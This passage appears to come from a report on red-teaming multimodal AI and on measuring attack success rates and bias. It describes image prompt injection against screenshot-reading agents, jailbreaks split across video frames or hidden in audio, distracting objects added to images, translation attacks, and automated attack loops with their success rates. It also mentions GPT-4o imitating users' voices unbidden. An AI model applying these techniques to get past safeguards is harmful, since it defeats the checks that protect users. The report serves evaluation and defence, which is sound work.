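They also generated several recordings from the same written description of a sound. Using 16 recordings instead of one raised the success rate on two open models, from 49% to 85% on MiMo-Audio and from 59% to 96% on Qwen2-Audio. Some of that increase comes from having more chances, but a tester who tries only one recording of each sound will still miss many weaknesses.

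Because video shows events in order, an attacker can spread a message over several frames that are each harmless on their own. A filter that checks frames separately will miss the message. Systems also often examine only a selection of frames, so a filter may miss a single forbidden frame if it and the model select different ones. Testers can look for both faults by moving the same material around within a clip and changing how long it stays on screen.

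Wang and colleagues compare ten red-teaming frameworks, including their own, and describe each as covering text, images or both. Buyers who need a video product tested should ask whether the supplier will test video or only still images.

### Images that give orders to an agent

An agent is a system that takes actions for its user, such as opening web pages, filling in forms or sending messages. Many agents work from screenshots, so an outsider can place instructions in an advertisement, a scanned invoice or a profile picture for the agent to read. This is called prompt injection through images. Checking the user's request will not reveal the attack, because the request is harmless. The agent has to distinguish its user's instructions from other text it sees.

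The possible damage depends on what the agent can do. An instruction to forward private emails does no harm if the agent has no access to email. Testers therefore put hostile images into a mock website or inbox and record the agent's actions as well as its answers.

*REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) measured a related weakness in 13 models that answered questions about driving, robot tasks and similar scenes. The models were wrong in 32.9% of cases without an attack. An extra picture containing misleading text raised this to 49.4%, and hostile instructions added to the typed prompt raised it to 64.8%.

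Lou and colleagues call these error rates "attack success rates", which makes some attacks look much more effective than they were. An optimised patch confined to part of the scene had a success rate of 33.0%, nearly the same as the rate of ordinary mistakes. Blending in a second picture without any optimisation reached 44.8%, more than some of the sophisticated attacks. All these figures measure wrong answers, which could do more harm if an agent acted on them.

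### Systems that produce pictures, voices and video

When a system produces media, the harm may lie entirely in the result. For example, a user of a photo-editing app might upload a picture of a classmate and ask for a change of clothing, in words that would be unremarkable in a fashion catalogue. The result could be a sexualised picture of a real person who never agreed to it. A filter that checks only the typed request is unlikely to flag it, and one that checks only the finished picture might detect nudity but could not tell a classmate from a consenting model.

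Testers need to try each type of input separately, because a developer may block a celebrity's name in a typed prompt but still accept an uploaded photograph of the same person. They also need to try sequences of harmless edits, since a system may refuse a change requested all at once but make it in three steps. Testers can use consenting adults or invented faces in place of victims, though the law prohibits some material even in testing.

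Developers therefore need to filter both inputs and outputs. In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the prompt filter and the image filter each caught forbidden pictures that the other missed.

Voices raise a similar problem because a filter that checks only the transcript cannot detect an imitation. "I've lost my phone, can you send money?" looks ordinary in text, but a scammer could say it in a copy of a daughter's voice. GPT-4o's voice check works because the assistant has only a few approved voices. A product that lets customers copy voices must confirm that each voice's owner has agreed, and testers can try to fool that check with a recording of someone else.

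Video combines the risks of faces and voices, and the order of the frames can create a harmful scene from harmless parts. Several automated tools described by He and colleagues search for unsafe outputs from image generators, and some use the finished picture to plan the next attempt. Another tool, TEAR, searches for unsafe outputs from video generators and takes the order of events into account.

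Checking the output also helps when it is text, because a dangerous answer reads the same whatever form the request took. Azulay and colleagues ran a small text classifier on the answers to their picture cipher, and it flagged most of the harmful answers and few of the refusals.

### Tools that attack in a loop

Automated tools can write attacks, send them to a model and revise them based on its answers. Typically, one language model writes the attack and another scores the answer. If the attack fails, the attacking model receives the score, often with a reason, and tries again.

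Wang and colleagues released OpenRT in January 2026 to run many such attacks under the same conditions. It contains 37 methods, some of which adapt to the model's answers. A judge model scores each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a success. Across 20 models the average success rate was 49.14%, ranging from 13.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 72.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Ten of the models received image attacks, and the rest received only text.

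Fixed templates mostly did badly against the strongest models. The most reliable method, EvoSynth, uses several cooperating AI agents to develop new text attacks. It succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 74% on Claude Haiku 4.5, while the best image attack on GPT-5.2 succeeded 65% of the time. A tester who examines only the image channel of a multimodal product may therefore miss the most effective attacks.

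TreeTeaming, from March 2026, also generates new strategies. A language model arranges them in a tree, with broad ideas as branches and specific attacks as leaves. In each round it either improves a promising attack or adds a new one. A second model builds the pictures with 11 editing tools, a checker confirms that they follow the plan, and further analysis sorts the failures by cause. Li and colleagues tested 12 models with 500 harmful questions, and their tool beat the rival methods on 11 of the models. It succeeded 87.6% of the time on GPT-4o and 61.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models. When a plain list replaced the tree, the rate for GPT-4o fell to 71.8%, because the new strategies tended to be small variations on existing ones.

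One of its discoveries was that a conspicuous harmless object can draw a model's attention away from a harmful request. When Li and colleagues added such an object to FigStep images, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 3.4% to 87.5%. As with the shopping assistant, a retest needs to include variants of the attack as well as the original.

ARENA, from August 2026, applies the loop to sound. Its controller, a language model trained on 2,000 examples, writes a harmless typed question and either a script or a description of a sound. Software turns the script or description into audio, and the target model describes the audio before answering the question. If the attack fails, the controller can simplify the sound, switch between speech and noise, or reword the question and try again, for up to 30 rounds.

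He and colleagues tested it on 520 harmful goals. It succeeded on 87.9% of them with Audio Flamingo 3, 75.4% with GPT-Audio, 71.5% with Qwen2-Audio and 68.1% with MiMo-Audio. Without the extra rounds, success on the three open models (all but GPT-Audio) was 23% to 30%, and most of the improvement came in the first ten rounds. Two fixed collections of audio attacks had success rates of at most 31.2%. When the researchers replayed successful attacks on a different model, 37% to 68% still worked, so a supplier can reuse old attacks but should also search for new ones.

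*A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) describes another tool, which combines elementary jailbreak strategies. The paper sorts 30 of these into six groups, by whether they apply to text or images and whether they change the layout, the meaning or the encoding. A language model picks one strategy from each group, and generators then produce the text and the picture. With at most ten attempts per request, the average success rate across five models was 95.48%. On GPT-5 it was 97.71%, after fewer than two attempts on average.

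For illegal activities, one of seven categories of harm, Zhao and colleagues also tested the image and text parts of the attack separately on GPT-5. Image strategies alone succeeded on 24% of requests, disguising the text alone on 94%, and both together on 100%. The comparison is biased against image strategies because the typed part of the image-only attacks still contained the original harmful request, which GPT-5's filters could catch.

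ARENA's results are easier to trust in one respect, because one judge guided its search and a separate one scored the final attempt. The controller therefore could not learn to exploit the scorer's errors. Zhao and colleagues used the same judge to decide when to stop and to calculate the success rate, which may have counted some answers that the judge wrongly rated as harmful.

### What human testers add

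Wang and colleagues say that manual testing is good at uncovering subtle weaknesses but is costly, hard to scale and limited in coverage. People are also less clearly ahead in inventiveness than they were. TreeTeaming, an automated method, started from a single example and produced strategies that scored as more varied than a collection of published ones.

People are still better able to notice failures that an automated search was not designed to find. Such a search usually looks for harmful answers to forbidden requests. When GPT-4o imitated testers' voices in its replies, it was not complying with a forbidden request, and a judge reading the transcript would have seen nothing wrong.

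Some automated judges work without access to the image or recording being tested. The judge in REDPHYS uses only the model's text, not the picture. ARENA's final judge compares the intended sound with the target model's written description of the recording, not with the recording itself. A person can play the clip, recognise sarcasm or fear in a voice, and notice that a generated face looks like a particular politician. Local knowledge also helps, since a gesture or costume may be an insult in one country and mean nothing in another.

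## What do attack success rates tell a reader?

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that a human or automated judge counts as having produced a harmful output. Developers and suppliers use it to compare models, check fixes and rank attacks. The rate depends heavily on the test as well as the model. For example, the image attack FigStep scored 1.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5 in one study and 33.0% in another.

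Most research on scoring has used text-only models. Its findings also apply to multimodal systems that answer in text, because the judge reads the same kind of answer whatever form the request took.

### Requests and thresholds

The name is slightly misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out. Most studies count requests rather than attacks. If a tester makes 50 attempts at each of 100 forbidden requests, the usual rate is the share of the 100 requests for which at least one attempt worked:

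**attack success rate = requests with at least one success ÷ requests tried**

Some of the requests may be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests, which various models had answered 31% to 52% of the time without any attack. Some asked only for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that one of the ten political requests clearly broke OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were acceptable. The original study had reported a jailbreak success rate of over 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but some of the answers it counted as successes were ones the models were allowed to give.

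The threshold for success also varies. The OpenRT tool counts only a score of 5 out of 5 as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counts any score of at least 3 out of 5, where 3 means partial compliance with many caveats. Appen, a data-labelling firm, effectively counted everything from 2, "mildly harmful", upwards. The three scales define their levels differently, but a partly compliant answer could easily count as a success under one threshold and not under another.

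### How far to trust the judge

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the results in three ways. The crudest method counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. The second used a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers. The third used a language model to judge whether the answer refused and how specific and convincing it was.

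One of the attacks translated the request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its average success rate was 96.0% as judged by the phrase list, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the language model. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. When the researchers read 50 of one model's answers, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

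None of the three judges was always the strictest. An attack that hides the request in layers of fiction scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the language model. Nguyen and colleagues did not have people label the answers independently, so these results show that the judges disagree but not which one was right in each case.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with people on 596 answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. A purpose-built classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it caught nearly all the harmful answers but raised some false alarms. Three general language models had a precision of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. Given 200 harmful answers, the model with the lowest recall of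 the three would flag about 12, and the one with the highest would flag about 130.

The language models' verdicts were also easy to change. Gao added innocent-looking framing around harmful text, leaving the text itself unchanged, and the verdicts reversed 57% to 100% of the time. A single sentence of refusal at the front was often enough. A system that apologises and then does what the attacker asked could therefore get a very good score.

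Errors like these can create a difference between two equally safe systems. On average, the rate that a judge reports is:

**reported rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)**

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. It nevertheless reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if it has a recall of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 16% on the first system's answers, but 90% and 30% on the second's. A tester who knows both error rates can work backwards:

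**true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)**

Both systems then come out at 50%. The correction needs error rates for each system, so people have to label a sample of answers from both.

Automated judges seem least accurate on the answers that matter most. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. They agreed that only 1,437 (22%) were harmful (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). Four other automated judges scored a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and on average did only slightly better than chance. Combining them did not solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them made the same mistake.

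This test was unusually hard because it left out the plain refusals that the first judge had passed as safe, which most judges would get right. The test also cannot show how many harmful answers the first judge missed. But a success rate is calculated from flagged answers, so a customer has good reason to ask how many of them a person has read.

### One attempt or a hundred

Attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

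**1 − (1 − p)^K**

If an attack works 2% of the time, the probability that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. One supplier could truthfully report a 2% success rate for this attack by counting single attempts, and another could report 87% by counting sets of 100 attempts.

The calculation assumes that every request is equally hard. If the attack instead always works on 2% of requests and never on the rest, the success rate is 2% after one attempt and still 2% after 100. Real tests usually fall between these extremes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore lets the chance of success vary between requests when it predicts the effect of more attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that near-identical attempts, random variations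 and attacks that learn from each failure all produce different curves of success rate against number of attempts. Testers who want to know the success rate after 100 attempts should make 100 attempts on at least some of the requests.

Comparisons between attacks often ignore the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 chances per request, while the older one had a single final answer. They also sent 160 unaltered requests to an old open model, Llama 2, 50 times each, with its output set to be very random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The judges were not identical, but repeated attempts may account for most of that jailbreak's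 success.

Repeating a request also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 100 harmless answers to the same request will produce at least one false alarm about 63% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 their 50 requests without any attack. With one answer per request, the success rate was 0% with all three judges. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% with the phrase list, 80% with the classifier and 50% with the language model. One of the researchers put it at about 42% after an informal reading. Even at that rate, a single refusal was poor evidence of safety.

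*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack on a request as successful only if every attempt works. Under this rule, an attack with a 90% chance of working each time has only about a 35% chance of passing ten attempts. This is useful to a customer who wants to know how dependable an attack is, but counting an attack as successful if any attempt works is better for estimating what a patient attacker could achieve.

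### What a clean result proves

Suppose that a supplier tries 300 independent attacks and none succeeds. The true rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, look for the p at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01**

The supplier can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials, a shortcut called the "rule of three", gives almost the same answer. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning behind the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and describes its use in medicine, where a complication nobody has yet seen may still occur.

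A limit of 1% on the attack success rate may be good enough for mild rudeness, but it is not very reassuring for an image generator that makes a million pictures a day if one in a hundred attacks could produce a sexual picture of a child. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 2,995 trials with no successful attack to support a limit of 0.1%, and 29,956 to support 0.01%.

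The trials must also be independent, and prompts often are not. If the 300 attacks were 30 ideas with ten variations each, the results within each group would tend to agree. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r measures how closely the results within a group match. With m = 10 and r = 0.1, the 300 prompts count as about 158 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 1.9%. Kaur counts 100 messages from an expert as one trial if each is based on the last reply.

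Even then, the limit applies only to inputs like those tested. Results from three hundred typed requests in English set no upper limit on the failure rate for photographed notes in Portuguese. A result with no failures also means little if the attacks were weak. Kaur recommends first trying the attacks on a model known to fail, to check that they can find the weakness.

A clean result from a test of ordinary size can still provide good evidence about common failures, but very little about rare ones. Kaur considers a test with 520 prompts that is meant to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. If no prompt produces a failure, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only about 1.3.

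### Appen's tests of eight models

Appen relied on human judges in a large test of multimodal models. Van Doren and Ford (2025) describe the first phase in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, and Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) add the second in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the study is now mainly useful for what it shows about method.

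Twenty-six testers wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. The prompts formed 363 pairs, each with one text-only prompt and one that combined text with a still image. Appen sent all of them to four models in the first phase and to their four successors in the second. Each model answered every prompt once, which produced 2,904 answers per phase. Raters who did not know which model had written an answer then scored its harmfulness from 1 to 5. Nobody rated answers to their own prompts. Seventeen raters in the first phase and 12 in the second gave a total of 82,256 ratings.

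The first three columns of figures in the table below come from the 2026 paper's table of success rates. The last two are calculated from the paper's counts of ratings.

| Model | Success rate | With image | Text only | Rated 3 or higher | Flat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 9% | 30% | 15.2% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 27% | 26% | 12.7% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9% | 5% | 12% | 5.7% | 12.9% |
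| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 19% | 20% | 8.2% | 1.4% |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 61% | 63% | 53.4% | 2.1% |
| Pixtral Large | 55% | 50% | 60% | 43.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 47% | 31% | 30.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen Omni | 34% | 35% | 33% | 26.9% | 40.0% |

Almost all the success rates match the share of individual ratings that were 2 or higher, so they are shares of ratings, although the papers describe them as shares of attacks or prompts. Collecting 12 to 17 ratings per answer reduces the effect of one rater's odd opinion, but it does not add attacks. The evidence for each model still comes from 363 ideas, each written in two forms.

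Some figures in the 2026 paper's main text disagree with this table. The text gives GPT-4o an attack success rate of 6.7% with images and 4.3% without, where the table has 9% and 30%. For Pixtral 12B with images, it gives 72% instead of 61%. Several of the text's figures closely match estimates in the 2025 paper from a statistical model that adjusted for differences between prompts and raters, so they may have come from the wrong table. The table itself gives Claude Sonnet 3.5 a rate of 9%, but the counts work out to nearly 11%, the figure in the 2025 paper.

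Ford and colleagues conclude that GPT and Claude became more vulnerable between generations. For GPT, that conclusion depends on how harmful a response must be rated for an attack to count as successful. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the share of ratings that were "mildly harmful" (2) rose from 4.0% to 13.9% and the "moderately harmful" (3) share rose from 5.8% to 7.2%, but the two most serious ratings together fell from 9.4% to 5.5%. If success starts at 3 instead of 2, the attack success rate falls from 15.2% to 12.7% for GPT but still rises from 5.7% to 8.2% for Claude.

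The raters changed along with the models, and the two groups appear to have had no members in common. Raters disagreed most often over whether an answer was a 1 or a 2, and Appen put its cutoff between those two scores. A second group that was slightly more willing to rate answers mildly harmful could have produced much of the increase. Appen could have checked this by having the new raters score a sample of the old answers.

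**Refusals.** GPT-4o often refused outright, while GPT-5 nearly always engaged with the prompt, usually harmlessly. The success rates above count refusals as safe answers. When refusals are excluded, 52% of GPT-4o's ratings were 2 or higher, compared with 27% of GPT-5's, which makes GPT-5 look much safer.

Attack success rates can legitimately be calculated with or without refusals in the total. A company that wants to know how often attackers will get something harmful should include refusals, because a refusal stops the attack. Excluding them shows how well a model handles the requests it answers. Van Doren and Ford recommend reporting both rates, which seems right, since a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. Testers also need to include harmless requests to detect this.

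The refusal counts also contradict the 2026 paper's explanation of Claude's low scores. The paper's main text says Claude refused most often in both phases, but the counts show that GPT-4o refused most often in the first phase and Qwen Omni in the second.

Overall, text-only prompts succeeded slightly more often than prompts with images, at 35% against 31%, although Van Doren and Ford had expected images to make attacks more effective. Much of the gap comes from GPT-4o, which was also far more likely to refuse a prompt that came with an image. Qwen VL Plus showed the opposite pattern, and for three of the four newer models the difference was two percentage points or less.

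The design of the prompts probably affected the results. In 211 of the 363 prompts with images, the picture was harmless and the harmful request was in the typed text, so a safeguard that checked only the text had a fair chance of catching it. Only 89 put the text inside the image. The results therefore provide little evidence about the disguised text, ciphers and collages that other researchers have used with more success.

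### A 60-fold difference and a threefold one

Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) covers Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, the two Mistral models that Appen also tested. Enkrypt AI, which sells safety software, turned 500 prompts about the sexual exploitation of children and 200 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons into pairs of text and images. The models answered in text, and people helped review the answers. On average, 68% of the prompts led to harmful content, and the figure for the weapons prompts was 90%.

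The headline claim was that the Pixtral models were 60 times more prone to produce child-exploitation content than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An attack success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a model with one-sixtieth of Pixtral's rate failed on at most 8 of the 500 prompts.

A few cases can change such a ratio greatly. Suppose Pixtral Large failed on 340 of 500 prompts, or 68%. If GPT-4o failed on five, the ratio is 68, and if it failed on ten, the ratio is 34. Because of chance, six failures in 500 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 2.6%, which would put the ratio between roughly 26 and 150. The evidence that Pixtral did far worse on these prompts is strong, but the ratio of 60 is not precise.

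The weapons results show the same problem. The report's summary says that the Pixtral models were 40 times more prone to produce weapons-related content, while a later page gives 18 times for Pixtral Large. In its press release, Enkrypt AI (2025) combined the two as "18-40 times". If Pixtral failed on 90% of the 200 prompts, the comparison model failed on about ten at a ratio of 18 and on four or five at a ratio of 40, so half a dozen answers could account for the discrepancy.

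In Appen's table, Pixtral Large's rate is only about three times GPT-4o's, at 55% against 19%. Raising Appen's threshold hardly changes this. But the two tests differ in other ways, and both results can be accurate:

- **The harms differ.** Appen's prompts included disinformation and conduct that was unethical but legal, where people may disagree about what a model should refuse. Sexual exploitation of children leaves much less room for doubt, and a developer may train a model to refuse it especially firmly.
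- **The attacks differ.** Half of Appen's prompts had no image. On those that did, Pixtral Large's rate was between five and six times GPT-4o's. The sample attacks in Enkrypt AI's report put the request inside the picture, as FigStep does, and other researchers have found that GPT-4o resists FigStep almost completely. An attack that one model can block and another cannot will produce a huge ratio.
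- **Ratios exaggerate differences between small numbers.** If GPT-4o's rate falls from 2% to 1%, the ratio doubles, although only one more prompt in a hundred is safe. Appen's gap between the two models was 36 percentage points. Enkrypt AI's cannot have been more than about 98, which is less than three times as large.

A customer choosing a model should therefore look at the rates for the harms and attacks that matter to its product. A company with an app for teenagers might reasonably give Enkrypt AI's result more weight, while a news organisation might care more about disinformation.

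Mistral did not dispute the figures when Euronews asked about them. Davies reports in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* that the company said it had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the results in detail. Mistral also said it was partnering with Thorn, a child-protection non-profit, on red teaming for this kind of material. Thorn told Euronews that it was not doing any red teaming with Mistral at the time, though the two were in discussions.

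### What a report must state

A reader can use a success rate only if the report explains how the testers got it. Chouldechova, Nguyen, Gao and Kaur each recommend details to publish, and together with the problems above they suggest the following minimum:

- **System:** the exact model version, the platform, the filters in place and any setting that makes its output more or less random. Enkrypt AI reached Pixtral Large through Amazon's cloud service and Pixtral 12B through Mistral's own, and such services may not apply the same safeguards.
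- **Requests:** how many there were for each kind of harm, where they came from, why an answer would be harmful and how many were variations on the same idea.
- **Attempts:** the number allowed for each request, when the testers stopped and whether each attempt built on the last. The report should give the rate for a single attempt as well as the total, and the result of repeating the plain request equally often.
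- **Judge:** who or what scored the answers, the score that counted as success, and the judge's precision and recall on a sample labelled by people. These may differ between models and attacks. The report should also say whether the same judge guided the attack.
- **Refusals:** how many there were, and whether they stayed in the total.
- **Counts:** the number of successes and the number of trials, in the same unit, with a confidence interval. "Six of 500" is more informative than "60 times less".

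Testers already have most of this information, but developers seldom publish it. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from developers of leading models and found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and its units were unclear. In that case, Anthropic reported harmful results for four of 328 prompts given to Claude 2, a text model, but the model had answered each prompt five times. Readers can't work out from those numbers what share of the answers were harmful, which matters more to someone using the product.

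Customers can avoid this by asking for the record of every attempt along with the summary. They can then apply a different threshold, leave out refusals or have someone reread the flagged answers. If the supplier kept only the final percentage, customers can't do any of this, and the report's examples may be its most useful part. A single forbidden picture that the developer can reproduce is enough to start a repair, even if nobody knows how often it would appear.

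## How does a bias audit differ from adversarial testing?

A developer can start a repair from one forbidden picture, but a single failure is weak evidence of bias. Suppose an assistant that answers questions about users' photographs refuses to describe a Black man standing in a doorway. Race may not be the reason, because the assistant also refuses some questions about photographs of white people. To find out whether it treats the two groups differently, an auditor has to ask many comparable questions about both and compare the refusal rates.

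Adversarial testers look for the worst that a system can do, and they change their approach after every attempt. That freedom would distort an audit. A tester who suspects racial bias and tries harder with photographs of Black people will find more failures there, even if the system treats everyone alike. Auditors therefore settle the inputs, the number of attempts and the scoring before they start. They also use mostly ordinary requests, because they want to know how the product treats the people who will use it.

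A system can do well in a bias audit and badly in adversarial testing, or the reverse. An image generator could pass a bias audit even if it produced forbidden pictures, as long as it produced them equally often for every group. Another might never produce a forbidden picture but still draw every surgeon as a man.

### Changing only the face

In ordinary photographs, people of different groups also differ in clothing, background and lighting, and a model may be reacting to any of these. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) controlled for these differences by having an image model edit only the faces in 48 real photographs of people in six occupations. Each photograph became ten, showing a man and a woman from each of five racial groups in the same clothes, pose and light. In 97.9% of the 480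 images, the face showed the intended race and gender.

The researchers then showed five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two versions of the same photograph. They asked which person earned more, which was better educated and which the user would feel more comfortable approaching. Each question was asked of 2,160 pairs. Some models favour whichever picture comes first, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and kept only consistent answers.

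The models tended to pick men as the higher earners and women as the safer people to approach. On income, they often picked people from nearly every other group over Black women, and they often picked white men. An auditor who averaged the answers to the income and safety questions might have concluded that gender hardly mattered.

A forced choice shows the direction of a preference better than its size. A model that estimates one person earns $100 a year more, and picks that person every time, will produce a win rate of 100%. It therefore helps that the researchers also asked the models to recommend a salary in dollars, given a portrait and a standard biography. They discarded 19.2% of the forced-choice comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer. That makes sense in a study of preferences, but an auditor checking whether refusals are equal would need those cases.

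Each photograph supplied 45 of the 2,160 pairs, so the pairs were not independent. Chen, Huang and colleagues therefore resampled whole photographs when they calculated confidence intervals.

### Accents and error rates

To audit speech recognition, testers compare the system's transcript with what each speaker said. The usual measure is:

**word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken**

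*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares nine speech recognisers. All had error rates of 1.5% to 3.5% on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of clear recordings. On Fair-Speech, which contains recordings from mobile devices, the rates ranged from 4.73% for one version of Qwen3 to 32.15% for Wav2Vec2-large. A low error rate on LibriSpeech was evidently a poor predictor of a recogniser's accuracy with more varied speakers.

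Wav2Vec2-large nevertheless had the smallest relative gap between ethnic groups. Its error rate for the worst-served group was 1.58 times its rate for the best-served one, compared with 3.13 to 4.04 times for three versions of OpenAI's Whisper. But its error rate for Black speakers was 41.6%, and it was more equal mainly because it was inaccurate for every group, which the paper calls "low-accuracy parity". Buying a larger model does not reliably fix unequal errors. The large version of Whisper did worse than the small one on Indian accents because it invented words.

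A voice assistant can also answer some speakers less accurately than others. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports a test of two closed models on spoken comprehension questions. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of questions correctly for voices with a General American accent and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented voices. The other model's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 89.8%. The models also responded differently to identical texts spoken in the same style by voices with different apparent identities.

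The OpenAI model's 5.7-point gap can look small or large depending on the measure. Its accuracy for Mandarin-accented voices was 94% of its accuracy for General American ones, but its error rate was about 1.9 times as high (11.9% against 6.2%).

### Who appears when nobody asks for a group

Auditors can give an image generator prompts that mention no demographic group and count which groups appear in the images. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, both of which now have successors. The prompts asked for "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", adding only the word "photorealistic". Each model received each prompt 400 times, for a total of 3,200 images.

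More than 96% of the images from each model fell into the study's "default white" category. The Google model's images skewed towards women and the OpenAI model's towards men, so switching suppliers would have reversed the gender imbalance but left the racial one in place.

Auditors can't ask an invented person about their race, so they have to judge by appearance. Warm lighting, make-up and shadows can change apparent skin colour, sometimes by more than one step on the Monk scale, a set of skin tones designed to represent people worldwide. Balestri's software therefore corrected the colours against the background and measured only facial skin. A classifier that makes more mistakes with one group than another can create a false difference between them, just as a faulty judge can distort an attack success rate in adversarial testing.

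Auditors can also hint at a group without naming it. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) describes prompts based on occupations, surnames and places that US census data strongly associate with particular racial groups. The method uses 50 examples of each kind and generates 100 images per prompt, all in the style of an identity photograph to make the faces easier to classify.

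Other audits name the group and examine how the generator portrays it. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) tested 27 generators with every combination of 14 racial or national terms, two sexes and eight occupations, requesting five images per combination, or 1,120 from each generator. Five pictures of a Nigerian woman pharmacist are too few to establish much about that combination, but pooling the occupations and sexes gives 80 pictures of Nigerians per generator. The researchers also left out each term in turn to see what the generators produced by default.

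An audit of who appears in generated images also needs a standard of comparison. Suppose women make up 30% of a country's surgeons and 40% of the surgeons in a generator's pictures. The generator shows too many women if it should match the workforce and too few if it should match the general population. No statistical test can show which standard is right, so the customer has to choose one, preferably before seeing the results.

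### Working out whether a gap is real

Suppose an auditor asks the photo assistant about 400 photographs of white people and 400 different photographs of Black people. It refuses 48 questions in the first group and 72 in the second, or 12% and 18%. The simplest measure is the difference, which is 6 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval is:

**difference ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]**

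Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions. The interval runs from about 1 to 11 points, so the gap is probably real but could be small. With only 100 questions per group and the same rates, it would run from about −4 to 16. That range includes zero, so chance could explain the whole gap. This would not mean the assistant had passed, because the results would also fit a gap of 16 points.

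Even with 400 questions per group, an audit can miss a real difference. If the true rates were 12% and 18%, the interval for the difference would exclude zero only about two times in three. The auditor would need about 550 questions per group to raise this to four times in five.

The other common measure, the impact ratio, compares rates of good outcomes:

**impact ratio = a group's rate ÷ the best-treated group's rate**

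The assistant answers 82% of the questions about Black people and 88% of those about white people, a ratio of 0.82 ÷ 0.88, or about 0.93. It also refuses questions about Black people one and a half times as often as those about white people. Both figures are correct, and a supplier could choose whichever suits its case, so a report should give the answer rate for each group.

Matched pairs give a more precise answer. Suppose the auditor instead makes two versions of each of 400 photographs, one showing a Black person and the other a white person. The assistant refuses both versions in 40 pairs and neither in 320. It refuses only the Black version in 32 pairs and only the white version in 8. The totals are still 72 and 48, but the auditor can ignore the 360 pairs in which race made no difference. If race had no effect, the other 40 should split about evenly, like coin tosses. A split at least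 as uneven as 32 to 8 would happen by chance only about once in 5,500 audits. Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test.

The interval for matched pairs is:

**difference ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] ÷ n**

Here b and c are the two kinds of disagreement, 32 and 8, and n is the number of pairs.

| Design | Refusals | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 separate photographs per group | 48 and 72 | 6 points | 1 to 11 |
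| 100 separate photographs per group | 12 and 18 | 6 points | −4 to 16 |
| 400 matched pairs | 48 and 72 | 6 points | 3 to 9 |
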